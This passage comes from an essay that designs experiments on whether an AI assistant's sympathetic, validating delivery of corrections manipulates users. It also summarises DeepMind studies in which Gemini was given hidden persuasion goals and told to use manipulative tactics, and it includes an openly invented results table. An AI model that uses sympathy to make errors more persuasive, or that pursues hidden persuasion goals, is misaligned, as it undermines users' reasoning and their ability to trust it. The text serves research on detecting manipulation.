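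Researchers can test this directly by showing a randomly chosen group of users this notice before the conversation: "This assistant acknowledges people's concerns before correcting them, because that can make a correction easier to consider." If validating delivery has the same advantage over plain delivery with and without the notice, the advantage doesn't depend on users not knowing why the assistant acknowledges their concerns. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, but the warning didn't explain the purpose of the sympathy.

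In an example from OpenAI's 2025 rules, a company instructs its customer service assistant to refuse refunds, to use empathetic language when customers complain, and to keep the instruction about empathy private. In OpenAI's approved answer, the assistant explains the refund policy but doesn't reveal that instruction. Many customers wouldn't mind, since they expect polite service from human staff who also have instructions. But some might feel differently about "I'm so sorry" if they knew it was part of the script for refusing them.

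A method can pass this test and still be manipulative, because guilt trips can work on people who recognize them. A harmless method can also fail, since a kind remark may sound insincere after someone explains its purpose. Researchers should therefore also ask users who know about the method whether they mind that the assistant used it.

### Does it help the truth more than a mistake?

Other philosophers define manipulation by its relation to reasons. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo adds that people can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason. A parent who books the next shot only because they like the assistant would be an example. One conversation can't show why the parent agreed, but an experiment can show whether sympathy makes people better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

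The experiment would cross two things, plain or validating delivery and a correct or mistaken assistant:

1. Participants rate how confident they are, from 0 to 100, in a list of true and false statements. The topics should matter to people without being dangerous, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.
2. For each participant, researchers randomly decide whether the assistant will dispute a false statement that the participant believes or a true one. The assistant is right in the first case and mistaken in the second.
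3. Researchers also randomly assign plain or validating delivery. The assistant drafts each reply plainly, and the validating version adds only an acknowledgement.
4. Participants talk to the assistant and rate the statement again.
5. Researchers debrief everyone.

The mistaken assistant also has to disagree with the participant. If it agreed with a false belief, the false messages would be welcome and the true ones unwelcome, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of agreement. The plain version should have neither sympathy nor insults, for the same reason as the blunt correction in the opening example.

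The mistaken replies should also contain flaws that a careful reader could spot, such as an anecdote offered as proof. If the false argument looked as good as the true one, nobody could tell them apart, whatever the tone. The flaws could be taken from real assistants' mistakes, so that they resemble what users encounter.

The researchers should not use vaccines as a topic for the mistaken assistant, because even a brief false belief could lead a parent to cancel an appointment. They should tell participants at the start that the assistant may make mistakes, and at the end exactly what it got wrong. A good model for this debriefing is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), in which sessions ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Participants should then rate the statement again, and anyone who still believes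 the error should get a further explanation.

### An invented result

The numbers below are invented. They show how far belief might move toward the assistant's position on the 100-point scale. Discernment is the movement when the assistant is right minus the movement when it is wrong.

| Delivery | Assistant right | Assistant mistaken | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Validating | 14 | 9 | 5 |

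Sympathy makes the assistant more persuasive by 4 points when it is right, from 10 to 14, and by 5 points when it is mistaken, so discernment falls. Sympathy seems to work more by charming people than by removing an obstacle to accepting the evidence. If it had only helped people weigh the evidence, the second row might have been 14 and 4, for a discernment of 10. A developer who tested only accurate corrections would see only the 4-point gain and might conclude that sympathy helps people accept evidence.

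Validating delivery could still leave users better informed on average. If *p* is the share of its disagreements in which the assistant is right, the average movement toward the truth is

plain: 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*)

validating: 14*p* − 9(1 − *p*)

Validating delivery moves users further toward the truth on average than plain delivery does, provided the assistant is right more than about 56 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the average user moves 11.7 points toward the truth with validating delivery and 8.6 with plain delivery. But this comparison gives equal weight to movement toward the truth and movement toward error. If movement toward error did ten times as much harm as the same movement toward the truth did good, the assistant would have to be right more than about 93 percent of the time for validating delivery to be better.

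So a style of delivery can be useful and still fail the test. A developer whose assistant is very accurate might accept users becoming less discerning. But the people the assistant misleads would be worse off, and the average benefit doesn't show that the method respects their reasoning.

Discernment is also a flawed measure because it can rise when a delivery makes the assistant more persuasive by the same proportion whether it is right or mistaken. If a delivery multiplied every effect by 1.5, belief would move by 15 points instead of 10 when the assistant was right, and by 6 instead of 4 when it was mistaken, so discernment would rise from 6 to 9. Researchers should therefore report all four averages and choose their main measure before they see the results.

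### How many people it would take

Small differences between deliveries need large samples. To compare two groups' averages, the approximate number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance, and 0.84 to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, the formula gives about 700 people per group. If the standard deviation is 25 points, that difference is just under 4 points on the belief scale, about the size of the invented improvement in accurate corrections.

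Detecting a change in discernment takes more people because the change is an interaction. The estimate combines four groups' averages instead of two, which doubles its variance (a measure of random error), so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a change of 0.15 standard deviations then takes about 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 in all. The invented 1-point drop is only 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it would take almost 20,000 people per group.

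A trial with 5,600 people would still be useful. If it produced the invented averages, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in discernment would run from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.6, so the trial could not show whether discernment had changed. But the interval for the increase in the mistaken assistant's influence would be roughly 3 to 7 points, which would be clear evidence that sympathy makes errors more persuasive. Developers need to know that even if they can't tell whether sympathy makes correct claims more persuasive by the same amount.

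Adjusting for people's starting beliefs would make the estimates more precise. If ratings before and after the conversation correlated at 0.7, the trial would need about half as many people. The researchers could also decide beforehand how large a loss of discernment they would accept, and test whether they could rule out a larger one.

### What else to measure

After the conversation, researchers should ask participants what the assistant thinks of the statement. If more people get this wrong after the validating reply, the sympathy has hidden the disagreement. The main analysis should still include those people, because dropping them would undo the random assignment and remove the users who missed the disagreement.

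The researchers should contact participants again several weeks later, because a change of mind that lasts only until the conversation ends is of little use to the parent. In the groups with the correct assistant, the follow-up would show how long the correction lasted, although the debriefing may have reinforced it. In the groups with the mistaken assistant, participants would already have learned the truth in the debriefing, so the follow-up could show only whether the debriefing had worked. This would still be useful to know, because an error from a sympathetic assistant might be harder to undo.

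The best way to measure willingness to return is to give participants a real choice. Before the debriefing, researchers could let them choose the same assistant or a different one for a second task. This would show whether people who preferred the validating assistant also learned more from it.

Reliance needs a similar test. In the second task, the assistant could answer several new questions, some of them wrongly, and participants could click a button to check a source. Trusting the assistant more is good only if people accept more of its right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. Anthropic similarly writes that people's trust in an AI should respond to whether the AI deserves it.

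### What Google DeepMind has already tested

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief about an issue in public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they named no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favored one side instead of talking to the model.

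Afterward, participants rated their belief again and could act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money. These behavioral measures would improve the trial described above, because whether the parent keeps the next appointment matters more than how they rate a statement.

The researchers distinguish process harm, which comes from trying to get around someone's reasoning even if the attempt fails, from outcome harm, which comes from a damaging change in belief or behavior. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcome harm, since it bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experiments can't ethically cause harm on that scale, so the studies use small changes in belief and behavior as a substitute.

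Gemini could use manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behavior. But how often it used those tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. Developers therefore can't count sympathetic phrases to find out whether sympathy manipulates users. They can't find out from automated benchmarks either, because those don't involve people whose minds might change.

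The studies don't compare plain with validating replies, or correct with mistaken ones, and the trial needs both comparisons. The researchers compared a conversation with a set of cards, which can't isolate the effect of delivery, and they assigned the model a side instead of varying whether it was right. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include honest persuasion as well as manipulation. They have published their materials, so another team could add the missing comparisons.

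The results differed between topics and between countries, so a finding about knuckle cracking in Britain may not apply to a frightened parent in India. For vaccine questions, researchers could run only the two groups in which the assistant is correct. That would show whether validation helps there without telling any parent something false, but they would have to use safer topics to estimate its effect when the assistant is wrong.
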